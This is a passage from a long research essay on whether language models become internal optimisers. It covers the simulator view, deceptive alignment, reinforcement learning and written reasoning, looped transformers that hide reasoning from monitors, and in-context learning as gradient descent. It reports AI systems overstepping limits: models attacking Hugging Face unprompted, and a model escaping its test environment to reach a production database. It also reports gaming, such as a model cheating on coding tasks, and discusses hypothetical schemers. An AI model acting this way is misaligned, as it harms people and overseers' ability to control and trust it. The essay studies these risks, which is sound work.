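David Krueger, an AI researcher who posted under the name capybaralet, objected on more general grounds. A model that already knows the true probability of the next token can't improve it by imagining how the text might continue. This follows from conservation of expected evidence, the rule that your current belief must equal the average of the beliefs you might hold after learning more, weighted by how likely you are to reach each one. For a next word w and possible futures f,

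P(w | text) = Σ P(f | text) × P(w | text, f), summed over all f.

For example, Maxwell's poem might continue in one of two ways. With probability 0.8 the poet keeps to the rhyme, and then the next word is "marigold" 90 per cent of the time. With probability 0.2 the poet abandons the rhyme, and then it is "marigold" 25 per cent of the time. Otherwise the word is "orange". (These numbers are invented.) An ideal predictor gives "marigold" a probability of

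0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.77.

If the predictor now simulates possible futures, it will produce the rhyming one four times out of five, which raises the probability to 0.90, and the other future once in five, which lowers it to 0.25. The average is still 0.77, and only the text the poet actually wrote would provide new information.

The probability of a document is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) uses this to show that minimising next-token loss is equivalent to maximising the likelihood of whole documents. A model that predicts every next token perfectly therefore also gets long-range structure right, including rhymes many lines apart.

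Maxwell answered that no real model is ideal, and that the argument was about what training rewards while a model still makes mistakes. Suppose a network ignores the rhyme scheme and gives "marigold" a probability of only 0.40. Its average loss at this word is about 0.82, compared with 0.54 for the ideal predictor, so gradient descent will favour any change that brings the estimate closer to 0.77. That change could be a search or, as Maxwell had granted, a learned rule about rhymes. Krueger had already conceded that estimating the probability efficiently in one forward pass might sometimes involve something like beam search.

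But a flawed network can't correct itself by consulting its own predictions. Suppose that, after "marigold", it gives one next line a probability of 0.9 and all others a combined 0.1. Adding up all the continuations that begin with "marigold" gives 0.40 × 0.9 + 0.40 × 0.1, which is the original 0.40. Beam search reaches a different answer only because it discards most continuations. Suppose it keeps only the likeliest continuation of each word, and the likeliest line after "orange" has a probability of 0.2. The two continuations then score 0.40 × 0.9 = 0.36 and 0.60 × 0.2 = 0.12, so "marigold" gets three quarters of the total, close to the correct 0.77. If ten equally likely lines could follow "marigold", however, the best would score only 0.04, and the search would favour "orange". Beam search therefore favours words with a predictable sequel, which helps only where real authors tend to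 choose such words.

Nostalgebraist agreed with Krueger and doubted that a network would split the work as Maxwell imagined, with one part making good predictions that ignore the future and another searching over them, because a search takes many parameters and the gain would be small. This is a plausible guess about what training finds, but it doesn't follow from conservation of expected evidence. Krueger's argument shows that adding a search to an ideal predictor would be useless, but it doesn't explain how a network comes close to being ideal.

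### Choosing "a" or "an"

Maxwell asked how often looking ahead would help, and one commenter answered "very frequently, perhaps universally". The commenter gave the example of choosing between "a" and "an", which depends on a word the author has not yet written.

Suppose a text reads "The animal in the cage was", and a model assigns probability 0.5 to "a tiger", 0.2 to "a lion" and 0.3 to "an orangutan" as the next two words. It should then assign 0.7 to "a" and 0.3 to "an" as the next word. The network could compute this by representing the three animals and adding up their probabilities for each article. It could also arrive at the same prediction without representing any particular noun, by having learned that words such as "ape" earlier in the passage make "an" more likely.

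People who expect internal optimisation can point out that a network using the first method evaluates several possible continuations at once and uses them to choose the present word. The commenter thought that transformers work this way on any subject, processing many possibilities in parallel and picking the one that looks best. Sceptics can reply that the model has only learned which article suits the context. Maxwell argued for lookahead but also classed the example as a learned heuristic, reasoning that a rule about articles would be hard to repurpose for planning in another domain.

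Neither method is a search by the 2019 definition. Adding up the probabilities of three animals doesn't select the animal that scores best on some objective. But a model would be planning internally if its representation of the coming noun affected its choice of article. There is some reason to expect this, because a sentence's probability can be broken down in any order. Another commenter suggested that it might be easier to learn what the sentence is about first and derive the article from that.

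An informal test on GPT-3 showed how hard it is to tell the methods apart from a model's outputs alone. The prompts described either a tiger or an orangutan, and the model's preferred article ("a" or "an") changed to match. But the descriptions used different words, and the tester acknowledged that a phrase like "clever great ape" might favour "an" through ordinary word statistics. A 2026 experiment on the same example is covered later, with the other evidence on planning.

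Part of the disagreement was about the word "myopic". Some people call a model myopic if it represents nothing beyond the next token, and the GPT-3 test was meant to show that GPT-3 is not myopic in this sense. Others call a model myopic if everything it computes serves to predict the next token, even if it also represents later ones. A model that represents the later word "orangutan" in order to choose "an" is myopic only in this second, weaker sense. It would not be myopic in either sense if it predicted the next token less accurately in order to predict later ones better.

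Next-token training is not fully myopic even in the weaker sense. Because attention draws on earlier positions, the loss on a later token also changes how the network processes earlier tokens. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) divides the training signal for a feature at a given position into three parts, which add up to the whole gradient. The feature may help to predict the next token (direct learning), or it may help at later positions that attend back to this one (pre-caching). It may also appear because it is useful at other positions and the network uses the same weights everywhere (circuit sharing).

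One of Rofin and colleagues' toy tasks shows that pre-caching can be essential. The first half of each sequence is random, and the second half consists of whichever tokens most often followed the token "A" in the first half. To succeed, a two-layer transformer has to mark the tokens that come right after an "A", although this doesn't help it predict the random tokens around them. When the researchers blocked the training signal from later positions, the models could not learn the task.

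They also studied how a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello represented squares that had no effect on which moves were legal next. Circuit sharing contributed most to these representations (a 95 per cent interval of 2.9 to 9.9 on their measure of influence). Pre-caching contributed less (0.6 to 3.1), and the interval for direct learning included zero. So a network may carry information about the future of a text or game mainly because it needs the same information elsewhere.

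Pre-caching weakens the claim that a text predictor has no incentive to prepare for later tokens. But storing a fact for later use doesn't require comparing possible futures, so pre-caching isn't search. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) suggests that GPT-2 did little pre-caching, and found more in larger models.

### The simulator view

In 2022 the pseudonymous writer Janus proposed that a model trained to predict text is best understood as a simulator. If a prompt begins a story about a smuggler, the model can continue it with the smuggler's plans. The smuggler has a goal, but the same model would write a customs officer's part just as readily. Janus called such characters simulacra and compared the model to the laws of physics, which apply to people without sharing their goals.

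The main argument for this view is that pretraining never rewards a prediction for its effects, because the next token always comes from the training text, whatever the model predicted. Janus therefore saw no reason for the model to develop preferences about the consequences of its output. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model's own outputs determine the score. Janus also argued that a predictor can simulate agents with any objective and any level of skill up to the limit of its own ability. Lower loss should then make the simulated characters more convincing, including the unskilled ones, without necessarily making the model itself more goal-directed.

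*Agentic GPT simulations*, a forum post with a similar outlook, describes possible evidence against this view. A model with the goal of minimising its total prediction error might answer every prompt with a string of zeros. The first few zeros would be terrible predictions, but after enough of them the next zero would be almost certain. This behaviour would be a sign that the model was planning for a goal the prompt did not supply. The post still warns that a sufficiently intelligent character simulated by the model might realise that it was in a simulation and pursue its goals in the real world.

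Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about AI risk, rejected the label "simulator" in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, arguing that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. A writer can multiply the primes 89 and 97, then write down 8,633 followed by the two factors. A model reading from left to right is given 8,633 first and has to factorise it. It can't predict the factors by retracing the writer's steps, because the writer started from the primes. Similarly, a person may spend an hour writing verses, while the model has only one pass through its layers to predict each token.

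This matters here because trying out possible divisors is a search. Accurate prediction of such lists would reward a model for learning that search or some other method of factorisation. Yudkowsky did not expect language models to manage this for large primes, and the example doesn't show how often predicting text rewards a method of this kind that a model could actually learn. One commenter objected that the essay shows only what the training task demands, while its title makes a claim about what trained models are.

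Defenders of the simulator view answered that critics had taken it too literally. In their reading, the model simulates the text, which develops one token at a time as the model runs repeatedly. The network need not contain a small model of the world and step it forward. This reading is easier to defend, but it implies very little about what happens inside a forward pass. It gives a reason to doubt claim (c), a persistent objective, but almost no reason to doubt claim (b), search over future outputs.

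### Whether a simulator could hide an optimiser

*Inner Misalignment in “Simulator” LLMs* accepts much of the simulator view but argues that it doesn't rule out mesa-optimisers. The post treats training as a search that favours simple programs that predict text well. One such program would simulate a clever strategist called Azazel, tell him that he is inside a language model, and output whatever he chooses. Azazel wants to make paperclips, but he predicts text accurately during training so that gradient descent keeps him, and stops when he works out that training has ended. The model would be deceptively aligned but look like an ordinary simulator from the outside.

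According to a related argument in an earlier post on the subject, a model has to do two things besides simulating the world. It has to decide which part of the simulation the prompt calls for, and it has to translate that part into words. As simulations become more complicated, these steps might need a general-purpose search, and the training loss would not determine what objective that search acquired.

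The obvious weakness of the Azazel story is that Azazel is complex. A program that predicts text directly seems bound to be shorter than one that simulates a genius who decides to predict text for his own reasons. Another commenter pointed out that gradient descent changes one network in small steps, rather than drawing programs at random and keeping those with low loss, so Azazel would have to be useful while still half built. The post doesn't explain why a demon would be a simpler result of training than an angel.

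Other objections concerned transformers specifically. The logit lens technique applies a model's final output step to the activations of its middle layers, and often produces a sensible guess at the next token. Critics took this as evidence that the network gradually refines a guess, with no separate stage for finding something to simulate and translating the result into a prediction. One critic thought transformers probably work like an enormous, approximate lookup table, in which many shallow patterns match features of the text and each adds its own prediction.

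The logit lens is weaker evidence than this suggests. It shows that intermediate results are in a form close to the final output, but a layer could compare several options and store the winner in that same form. The defender of search made a similar reply but conceded that current transformers probably can't run a general-purpose search at that stage. The defender took this as a reason to doubt that transformers could ever reach general intelligence. The critic argued instead that, because transformers had been the leading architecture for over five years, general-purpose search might not be very important for powerful thinking.

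Another participant took a middle position. They were more than 90 per cent confident that training tends towards mesa-optimisation in some weak sense, but 75 per cent confident that it does not tend towards agent-like mesa-optimisers in GPT-like models without fine-tuning. These figures were guesses, but they show how someone can accept claim (a) or a mild form of (b) and still reject (c).

### Plans from a model without goals

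Even if the sceptics are right that predicting text does not require internal search, a model may write a program that optimises. *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* tells the story of a very capable text predictor with no wants, no memory between runs and no ability to plan beyond a single forward pass. Its owner asks for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and it suggests buying them online. Asked for a better way, it writes a short script that would prompt the model for a list of ideas, prompt it again for code to carry out each idea, and run the code.

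The model in the story was trained to give good answers, and a program that tries many approaches is a good answer. The model has no hidden motive. The owner reads the script and doesn't run it. If the owner had run it, some of the new programs might have detected that they were poorly coordinated and written better ones, until the whole system was improving itself to get more paperclips.

In this story, a script outside the model does the searching, and the objective is a sentence about paperclips that the script puts at the start of every request. By the 2019 definition, the model is not a mesa-optimiser, though the system that contains it is an optimiser. The story therefore doesn't count against the sceptics' view of what happens inside a network, but it does mean they can't infer from that view that a text predictor is safe to connect to other software. It is only a thought experiment,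 and it assumes the model can write code that keeps working despite the model's errors.

### What the position predicts for larger models

If the sceptics are right, a larger model trained only on text should look slightly further ahead than a smaller one, up to a limit. Suppose scaling raises the typical probability of the correct token from one quarter to one third. The chance of predicting the next ten tokens exactly then rises from about one in a million to one in 59,000, a large improvement but still too low to be of much use. Lookahead should therefore stay local and appear mostly where the text makes later tokens predictable, as with grammatical articles, rhymes or the solution to a chess problem.

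If predicting text does not require internal search, researchers should find many mechanisms of this sort inside the network, each suited to its own kind of text. Finding a single routine that compared possible futures in verse, chess and computer code would be strong evidence against this view. Maxwell thought such a routine possible. Maxwell's proposed test, which uses an external beam search, would not show which side is right about a strong model, because both sides expect little improvement.

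If the simulator view is right, larger models will portray goal-directed characters more skilfully, and those characters' goals will still change with the prompt. A model that pushed unrelated texts towards the same outcome would be evidence against this view.

Some sceptics also expected scaling to bring only modest gains in ability. *larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]* forecast that larger models would more easily produce text that sounds like abstract reasoning, but would stay weak at this relative to their other abilities, and that little would come of it. Today's leading models reason far better than it predicted, but developers have also trained them with reinforcement learning, so they don't refute the forecast for models trained only on text.

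## The case that reinforcement learning and long reasoning matter more than size

Some researchers think that GPT-3 differs from the agents of 2026 mainly in what developers reward them for and how they run, and that these differences, rather than size, decide whether a model becomes an optimiser. Hubinger has moved much of the way towards this view. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he argues that training on a purely predictive loss produces a predictor and not an agent, and that this has stayed true through a great deal of scaling. In early 2024 he put the chance of catastrophic misalignment from scaled-up pretraining alone at 5 to 10 per cent, and by late 2025 he had lowered it to 1 to 5 per cent. In 2024 he put the chance from reinforcement learning on long real-world tasks at 20 to 25 per cent, and this remained the case he worried about most.

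*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* had already described in 2022 how neural networks that choose actions could learn to plan towards goals they represent internally, and how those goals might come to cover a broad range of situations. *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* goes further than Hubinger, predicting that powerful AI will consist of reinforcement learning agents more like MuZero, a 2019 game-playing system, than language models.

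### From GPT-3 to the agents of 2026

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tested AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid for, and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025 the best agent did so on 2.5 per cent of projects. Thirteen months later, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. *An Alien Mind*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), describes reasoning models that operate computers, work with people and each other, and carry out research projects. On the day it appeared, OpenAI reported 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, according to *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026).

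We can't tell from these figures which change was responsible, so we have to consider separately how each one would affect the chance of a mesa-optimiser.

Reinforcement learning scores the whole answer, where pretraining scores every token against what somebody wrote. Suppose that people writing up a certain kind of problem use method A four times out of five and method B otherwise, and that the model would succeed with A 30 per cent of the time and with B 60 per cent. (These numbers are invented.) A perfect text predictor copies the authors' habits and succeeds

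0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 36 per cent

of the time. Reward for success pushes the model towards B every time, and it then succeeds 60 per cent of the time. Krueger's argument that an ideal predictor gains nothing by looking ahead has no grip here, because the model is no longer estimating what an author wrote. It is choosing, and a chooser does better by knowing which method will work. Outcome reward therefore supplies what Janus found missing from pretraining, an incentive to select outputs by their consequences. But a learned rule, "use B on problems like this", would earn the same reward, so the incentive doesn't show that a search forms.

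People have disagreed about how much this changes the simulator view. In one online discussion, a participant suggested that a network trained to portray agents of every level of success stays a simulator, but that for a network trained only towards the top score, being the top-scoring agent is easier than portraying it. Someone else replied that a simulated agent could treat the surrounding network as part of its environment and cause much the same trouble. In 2020, a contributor to a different thread had called the contrast spurious, seeing no reason why a learner that forms inside a reinforcement learning system should be more agentic than one that forms inside a text predictor.

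In reinforcement learning, a model continues text it wrote itself, so it has to deal with its own mistakes, which never happens in pretraining because the text comes from other people. When the model makes a mistake, attempts in which it notices and goes back tend to score better, so training makes going back more common. Gradient descent can probably produce this kind of search, carried out in written text, more easily than a search inside the model's layers. A model pretrained on human writing can already propose ideas and check them, because people do both in writing, and reinforcement learning only has to get it to combine these habits at the right moments. Pachocki describes OpenAI's early results on reasoning, from a 2023 project called RLSlow, as drawing out a capability of pretrained models. However, reward can only strengthen methods that sometimes appear in the model's attempts.

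Written reasoning gives the model more steps in which to search, and more decisions to make about how to use them. One alignment researcher has argued that any predictor faces trade-offs over what to spend time thinking about and what to store for later, and that a predictor that made some of these choices by predicting their consequences would eventually beat one that relied on fixed rules. A single forward pass leaves little room to make choices this way, but in a long chain of thought the model repeatedly decides whether to continue, check or start again, and its final score depends on those decisions.

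Tools make search easier for a model. GPT-3 could only have predicted what a piece of code would do, but an agent can run the code and read the error message. It can try three fixes and keep the one that works without an accurate internal model of the computer, so training has to build less machinery. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, had Astra redraw a photograph in a browser version of MS Paint by moving the mouse. He also cites reports that OpenAI bought tens of thousands of Mac Minis and Mac Studios for reinforcement learning, which would fit with training models to use ordinary desktop software.

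Memory affects how long an objective can last. GPT-3 worked within 2,048 tokens and kept nothing afterwards. An agent that saves notes can pick up the same aim in a later session. The aim is stored in a file that anyone with access can change, even though it looks like a persistent objective from the outside.

Hubinger's own argument concerns tasks lasting hours, the only item on the list that bears directly on claim (c), a persistent objective. His example is an AI chief executive. Money, influence and staying in operation help with almost any long-run business goal, so rewarding long-run success rewards acquiring them. He thinks that doing well at such tasks takes a coherent agent with long-term goals, and that enough training on them would therefore create one. He expects most such agents to become deceptively aligned, behaving well so that training doesn't change their goals. Rewards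 would then no longer shape those goals.

Each step in this argument could fail. A long project might need only a series of short ones and a decent to-do list. Hubinger also said in 2025 that developers had hardly begun to train on tasks like this. He gave Vending-Bench, a test in which a model runs a business, as an example of what such training might use.

Since then, agents have at least shown that they can pursue one objective for a long time. In July 2026, several of OpenAI's models attacked the AI company Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. 华尔街见闻's *RSI真的来了！OpenAI首席科学家：我们已造出异星心智，全人类都要刹车了*, a Chinese report on Pachocki's essay, says that an unreleased model broke out of its test environment and spent dozens of hours working through outside networks until it got the answer to its task from a production database. It followed a rule against manipulating people but broke most of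 its other rules. This is strong evidence of sustained effort, but the model was trying to answer the question it had been given, so the incident doesn't show that it had a goal it would carry over to the next task.

### How many steps written reasoning adds

A forward pass through GPT-3 applies 96 layers in sequence. A longer prompt doesn't lengthen the sequence, because attention in each layer only reads what the layer below computed at earlier positions. The result at the top can get back to the bottom only if the model writes a token and then reads it. If a model with 96 layers writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning, the longest chain of dependent steps is

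96 × 10,000 = 960,000 layer applications.

A model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning runs through its layers 10,000 times. To do the same amount of sequential computation in one pass, a network would need 10,000 times as many layers. The original GPT-3 could have run about 197,000 layer computations in sequence by filling its window of 2,048 tokens with its own writing, but nobody had trained it to make good use of them. This illustrates the view that training a model to reason at length matters more than making it larger.

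The 960,000 figure is an upper limit on sequence length and a poor measure of how much useful work gets done. The only information that passes from the top of the network back to the bottom is the choice of token. With a vocabulary of 50,000, one token carries at most about 16 bits, so 10,000 tokens carry at most about 160,000 bits. Later passes can also read activations from earlier ones, but each layer can read only activations produced by lower layers.

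In theory, writing out intermediate steps lets a transformer do more serial computation. According to *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), the number of layers limits the serial computation of a transformer that answers immediately, while writing T intermediate tokens raises the limit to T. In its experiments on three tasks believed to be inherently serial, transformers without written steps needed a huge number of layers or failed completely. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) relates the number of written steps to the input length n.

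| Steps written before answering | What an idealised transformer can do |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems within TC⁰, a class that circuits of fixed depth can solve |
| About log n | Slightly more at best, with no known problem where it helps |
| About n | Run any finite-state machine, a device that updates a fixed set of states as it reads |
| About n² | Decide whether a route connects two points in a network of one-way links |
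| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

The route problem matters most here because finding a path through a maze is a standard example of search. No transformer of fixed depth can solve it in a single pass for inputs of every length, assuming some widely believed conjectures in complexity theory. A transformer can solve it if it writes out n² steps for an input of n tokens, which is on the order of 10,000 steps for a maze described in 100 tokens. A more recent survey, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), finds that essentially all known results without a chain of thought still fall inside TC⁰, and that transformers with an unlimited chain can simulate any Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer.

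These theorems concern what a model could do with some setting of its weights. They don't show that gradient descent finds that setting, and the constructions use a simplified form of attention. They also don't rule out search within a single pass. A network can evaluate many candidates in parallel in one layer, and a short maze may need only a few dozen steps. Fixed depth does rule out a long search in which each step depends on the one before. So if scale alone had produced deep internal searchers, their searches would have had to fit into a hundred or so layers. Reinforcement learning on written reasoning removes that limit at any model size.

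### Re-reading and recurrence

A recurrent network passes a hidden state from each step to the next. GPT-3 has no such state, and in 2020 people argued online over whether that made it less likely to be a mesa-optimiser. One participant saw no real difference between having a history and being recurrent. A hidden state summarises earlier steps, so a transformer with access to the whole history could recompute it.

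A critic answered with a game in which a player picks a secret number, announces a scrambled version that is practically impossible to unscramble, and later has to reveal the original. A recurrent network can hold the number in its state, but a transformer sees only the scrambled version. The critic soon withdrew the objection, because the transformer can pick the same number again if the random bits used to pick it appear in the history. Another commenter made an objection that has aged better, which was that GPT-3 did not control the history but would control a recurrent memory.

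The original claim came with the caveat that the network needs enough layers, and formal results show how much this matters. A recurrent network can easily run a finite-state machine because it updates its state at every token. Merrill and Sabharwal's results imply that a fixed-depth transformer that answers at once can't run every such machine once the inputs get long enough. Re-reading is therefore not equivalent to recurrence for real networks. Writing notes comes much closer, and it also lets the model control its own history.

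In 2020, Hubinger expected future large models to have more recurrence, and some now do. A looped transformer, also called a recurrent-depth model, sends its activations through the same block of layers several times before it produces a token. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (2026) lists several such open models. One has 3.5 billion parameters, and users can increase its number of loops when they run it. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites proofs that a looped transformer can carry out any deterministic computation that a chain of thought can, in the same number of iterations.

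OpenAI uses looping in part of GPT-6 Astra, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* Looping keeps intermediate steps out of the written text, which people monitoring the model rely on, and several critics feared that other companies would copy the technique and extend it. OpenAI replied that it had limited the looping to keep Astra's reasoning legible. 凤凰网's *OpenAI新Transformer火了，Astra架构首次曝光* (2026) reports Pachocki as saying that the depth of computation in OpenAI's most advanced models is at most twice GPT-4's. If so, looping has at most doubled the serial steps per token, which is far less than the thousandfold gains from written reasoning.

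That ratio could change. In *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals*, Liu (2026) trained a looped model with only 7 million parameters. It solves 97.9 per cent of a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles without generating any text, and keeps improving beyond 20,000 effective steps. Earlier looped models tended to overwrite correct deductions, or even finished solutions, as they kept looping, but Liu's design learns which results to keep. However, it is a puzzle solver, not a language model. In the looped language models that Zhang (2026) studied in *Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free*, every loop gives a readable guess at the same next token, and later guesses are mostly better, which looks more like refining one answer than comparing several.

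### Whether a search in writing counts

Suppose a model has to fix a bug. It writes down three possible causes, works out what each would lead to, runs a test, rules out two and fixes the third. The whole process is a search over possibilities for one that meets a criterion, but no single forward pass has to do more than produce a sensible next token. People can therefore reasonably disagree about whether the model meets the 2019 definition of a mesa-optimiser.

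On one reading, this clearly counts as mesa-optimisation. The definition applies to the trained model as it runs, and writing out its reasoning is part of how a reasoning model runs. Its objective is written in plain words ("the tests must pass"), which is more explicit than any pattern of activations is likely to be. Reinforcement learning also shaped the search procedure by rewarding the model for proposing and discarding ideas well. In the story about the paperclip script, a program outside the model did the searching, but here there is no external loop and the model itself determines when to try something else. The danger the 2019 paper described, skilful pursuit of the wrong objective, would presumably also remain when the pursuit is in English.

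The case against calling such a model a mesa-optimiser is that its objective came from the user and not from training. An operator could stop the model halfway, replace "make the tests pass" with "make the program shorter", and expect it to carry on with the new aim. The operator could also hand the half-finished notes to a different model. If editing the text is enough to change the objective, then the objective is in the document, and the weights contain only a general skill at continuing documents of this kind.

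Editing the aim stated in the model's written reasoning would test this. If the search follows the new aim, the objective was in the text, and the model searches without having a goal of its own. If the model still prefers fixes that would satisfy a grader, its weights contain a criterion that it applies to the candidates, and that criterion is a mesa-objective in the full sense. It seems better to count written search as mesa-optimisation of type (b), search over future actions, whenever training shaped it. Whether it is also type (c) then depends on the results of experiments like this one.

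All this assumes that the search takes place in the text. *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* proposes testing this by putting the reasoning into plain words about every 1,000 serial steps and having the model continue from the translation. The post gives an 80 per cent chance that performance would stay high for the models of late 2025, and a 50 per cent chance for the first AI that speeds up safety research tenfold. The lower figure may reflect a trend that Pachocki has described. According to 虎嗅网's *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* (2026), a commentary critical of his essay, he thinks written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to how models think, partly because stronger pretraining lets them think well without writing anything down.

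### The benign-character reading

The same post makes the best case against reading too much into reinforcement learning. It discusses scheming, which means performing well in training in order to protect long-term goals and is close to what Hubinger and colleagues called deceptive alignment. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, can reason about consequences for thousands of steps and has a great deal of information about how developers train AI. In 2022 the writer might have expected such a model to scheme, but its reasoning in ordinary training showed no sign of it, even in a version whose developers put no pressure on the reasoning to look harmless. The writer's estimate of the chance of scheming in the first AIs that could speed up alignment research tenfold fell from about 25 to about 15 per cent.

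An older reason for comfort was that in a network that gets a single pass, reasoning about how to game the training uses up steps that could have gone into the task. That reason no longer applied by then, because a model with thousands of steps to spare loses little by such reasoning. The post mainly argues instead that reinforcement learning teaches a model rather little. A few megabytes of transcripts are enough to turn the pretrained model into a reasoning model, while the weights that hold what it learned from text take up terabytes. By a rough calculation, a pass-or-fail grade on a 10,000-token answer carries at most one bit, while the same length of human text carries about 20,000 bits if a model typically gives the right token a probability of one quarter. So the reasoning stays close to how people write when they work on problems, and people who try very hard at mathematics are seldom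 plotting anything. The post also estimates that nearly all of R1's reinforcement learning went into improving at the tasks, since the model was probably trying as hard as it could within the first ten updates.

One objection, which the post acknowledges, is that a few kilobytes could be enough to point a model at a goal that its pretraining already describes in detail. The post responds that models don't know how the grader will score them, so it is more efficient for training to settle on a character that tries in the right way than on one that works out each time what the grader will reward.

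A commenter who had studied OpenAI's models disputed that part. One model from partway through a reinforcement learning run had produced long guesses about what the reward might be in one environment after another, and its reasoning had become harder to read as training went on. The post's author replied that those environments contained prompts that pointed towards breaking rules, and that theories of scheming predict scheming in other environments too. The commenter thought R1 had no hidden long-term goals because nobody had yet trained it much on long tasks. Another reader thought that human-like wording reveals little about the computation that produces it. The post's author accepted this for single forward passes, but not for the written reasoning.

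Around the same time another researcher defended a bolder claim, that developers were getting alignment more or less by default. The researcher argued that more reinforcement learning had made models better at doing what developers wanted, and that in experiments where models deceived people, the set-up often implied that the user wanted deception. Models had also learned about seizing power as a means to other ends, yet never mentioned it in their reasoning. Readers objected that in their experience models invented quotations, and one cited Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.5 cheated on impossible coding tasks 35 per cent of the time, even when the prompt asked it to report the problem instead. Another compared the lack of reasoning about power to how a chess program doesn't steer towards good endgames until it is strong enough to recognise them.

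Hubinger disagreed more narrowly. He too thought that current models were mostly well aligned and that modest amounts of reinforcement learning mainly draw out a character the model already has, but he expected this to change in two ways. As models become more capable, a convincing imitation of a superintelligence would start to earn more reward than an imitation of a film robot. And if long tasks reward gathering power, a benign character would survive training only if it gathered power too. His opponent answered that training starts from a character that is already decent, rather than picking at random from all possible agents, and that each generation of models can help supervise the next.

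Pachocki is less confident about that starting point. In 华尔街见闻's paraphrase, goodness learned from text does not survive heavy optimisation, and a broadly kind model learns motivated reasoning if it is pushed hard enough on difficult problems. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes something similar in models already in use, and says the cause is badly designed rewards for tasks that are hard to check. But it attributes the misbehaviour to drives, heuristics and rationalisation, and expresses doubt that the models are actively optimising for anything. If that is right, reinforcement learning can spoil a benign character without producing a mesa-optimiser.

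The benign reading is compatible with a mesa-optimiser. A character that tried to be helpful in every conversation, and chose its plans accordingly, would have a persistent objective as this debate defines it. So Hubinger and the optimists disagree mostly about inner alignment, and about how much training on long tasks a decent character can undergo and remain decent.

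## Whether learning from a prompt is internal optimisation

Claim (a), that a model runs an optimisation step on the data in its prompt, stems from GPT-3's ability to pick up a task from examples. Brown and colleagues trained eight models, the smallest with 125 million parameters, and found that accuracy across 42 benchmarks rose faster with model size when the prompt contained several examples than when it contained none. On the TriviaQA benchmark, the largest model scored 64.3 per cent with only an instruction, 68.0 with one example and 71.2 with several.

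In a later forum discussion, someone argued that this makes every large language model since GPT-3 a mesa-optimiser, at least in a weak sense. Some researchers outside alignment routinely use the term this way. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024), a review of how people and neural networks combine familiar parts into new wholes, applies "mesa-optimization" to any learning algorithm that runs in a network's activations. Such an algorithm may update quite differently from the one that trained the weights.

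Improvement with more examples doesn't show how a model learns from them, since it may only be recognising a task from its training. Regression is a cleaner test because the model has to work out the particular numbers from the prompt. *Meta-in-context learning in large language models* (2023) found that GPT-3 matched or slightly beat a standard Bayesian method at fitting lines to data in its prompt, and that it improved from one regression task to the next within the same prompt. But quite different procedures can give similar answers, so these results don't establish that GPT-3 was running a fitting procedure internally.

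### How an attention layer can take a gradient step

An attention layer computes three lists of numbers at each position in the text: a query, a key and a value. To update a position, it multiplies that position's query with the key at each other position, entry by entry, and adds up the products. The sum is the weight it gives to the other position's value. Standard transformers then apply softmax, a function that makes the weights positive and scales them to sum to one. Linear attention leaves out this step, which makes the mathematics much easier.

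The derivation below follows von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, simplified to one dimension. A prompt contains N pairs of numbers (xᵢ, yᵢ), followed by a new input x* whose output the model has to predict. A straight line through the origin, y = wx, has the loss

L(w) = (1/2N) Σ (wxᵢ − yᵢ)².

One step of gradient descent with step size η changes w by

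Δw = (η/N) Σ (yᵢ − wxᵢ) xᵢ,

and therefore changes the prediction for the new input by

Δw · x* = (η/N) Σ (yᵢ − wxᵢ)(xᵢ · x*).

The right-hand side has the same form as linear attention, where the key at each example is xᵢ, the query is x*, and the value is the current error, yᵢ − wxᵢ. If the layer multiplies its sum by η/N, it changes the prediction by the same amount as one step of gradient descent. When w starts at 0, the initial errors are the yᵢ, which are already in the prompt.

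The next layer needs the new errors to take another step. The first layer can supply them by making the same update at every example, which subtracts from each target yᵢ the amount the line now accounts for. The next layer then fits what is left. Because the network changes the data, the weight w never has to appear in the activations, but an observer can infer it from the predictions.

For example, suppose the points are (1, 2) and (2, 4), the new input is 3, the starting weight is 0 and the step size is 0.2. With two points, η/N is 0.2 / 2 = 0.1. The products of key and query are 1 × 3 = 3 and 2 × 3 = 6.

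| Layer | Errors at the two points | Added to the prediction | Implied weight | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 and 4 | 0.1 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 and 2 | 0.1 × (1 × 3 + 2 × 6) = 1.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 and 1 | 0.1 × (0.5 × 3 + 1 × 6) = 0.75 | 1.75 | 5.25 |

The true answer is 6. Each layer halves the remaining error, so ten layers would come within 0.006 of it.

The speed depends on the step size. With a step of 0.4, a single layer would have given exactly 6, and with any step above 0.8 the predictions would get worse with each layer. The best step depends on the inputs in the prompt, but training has to build one step size into the weights before the model sees those inputs.

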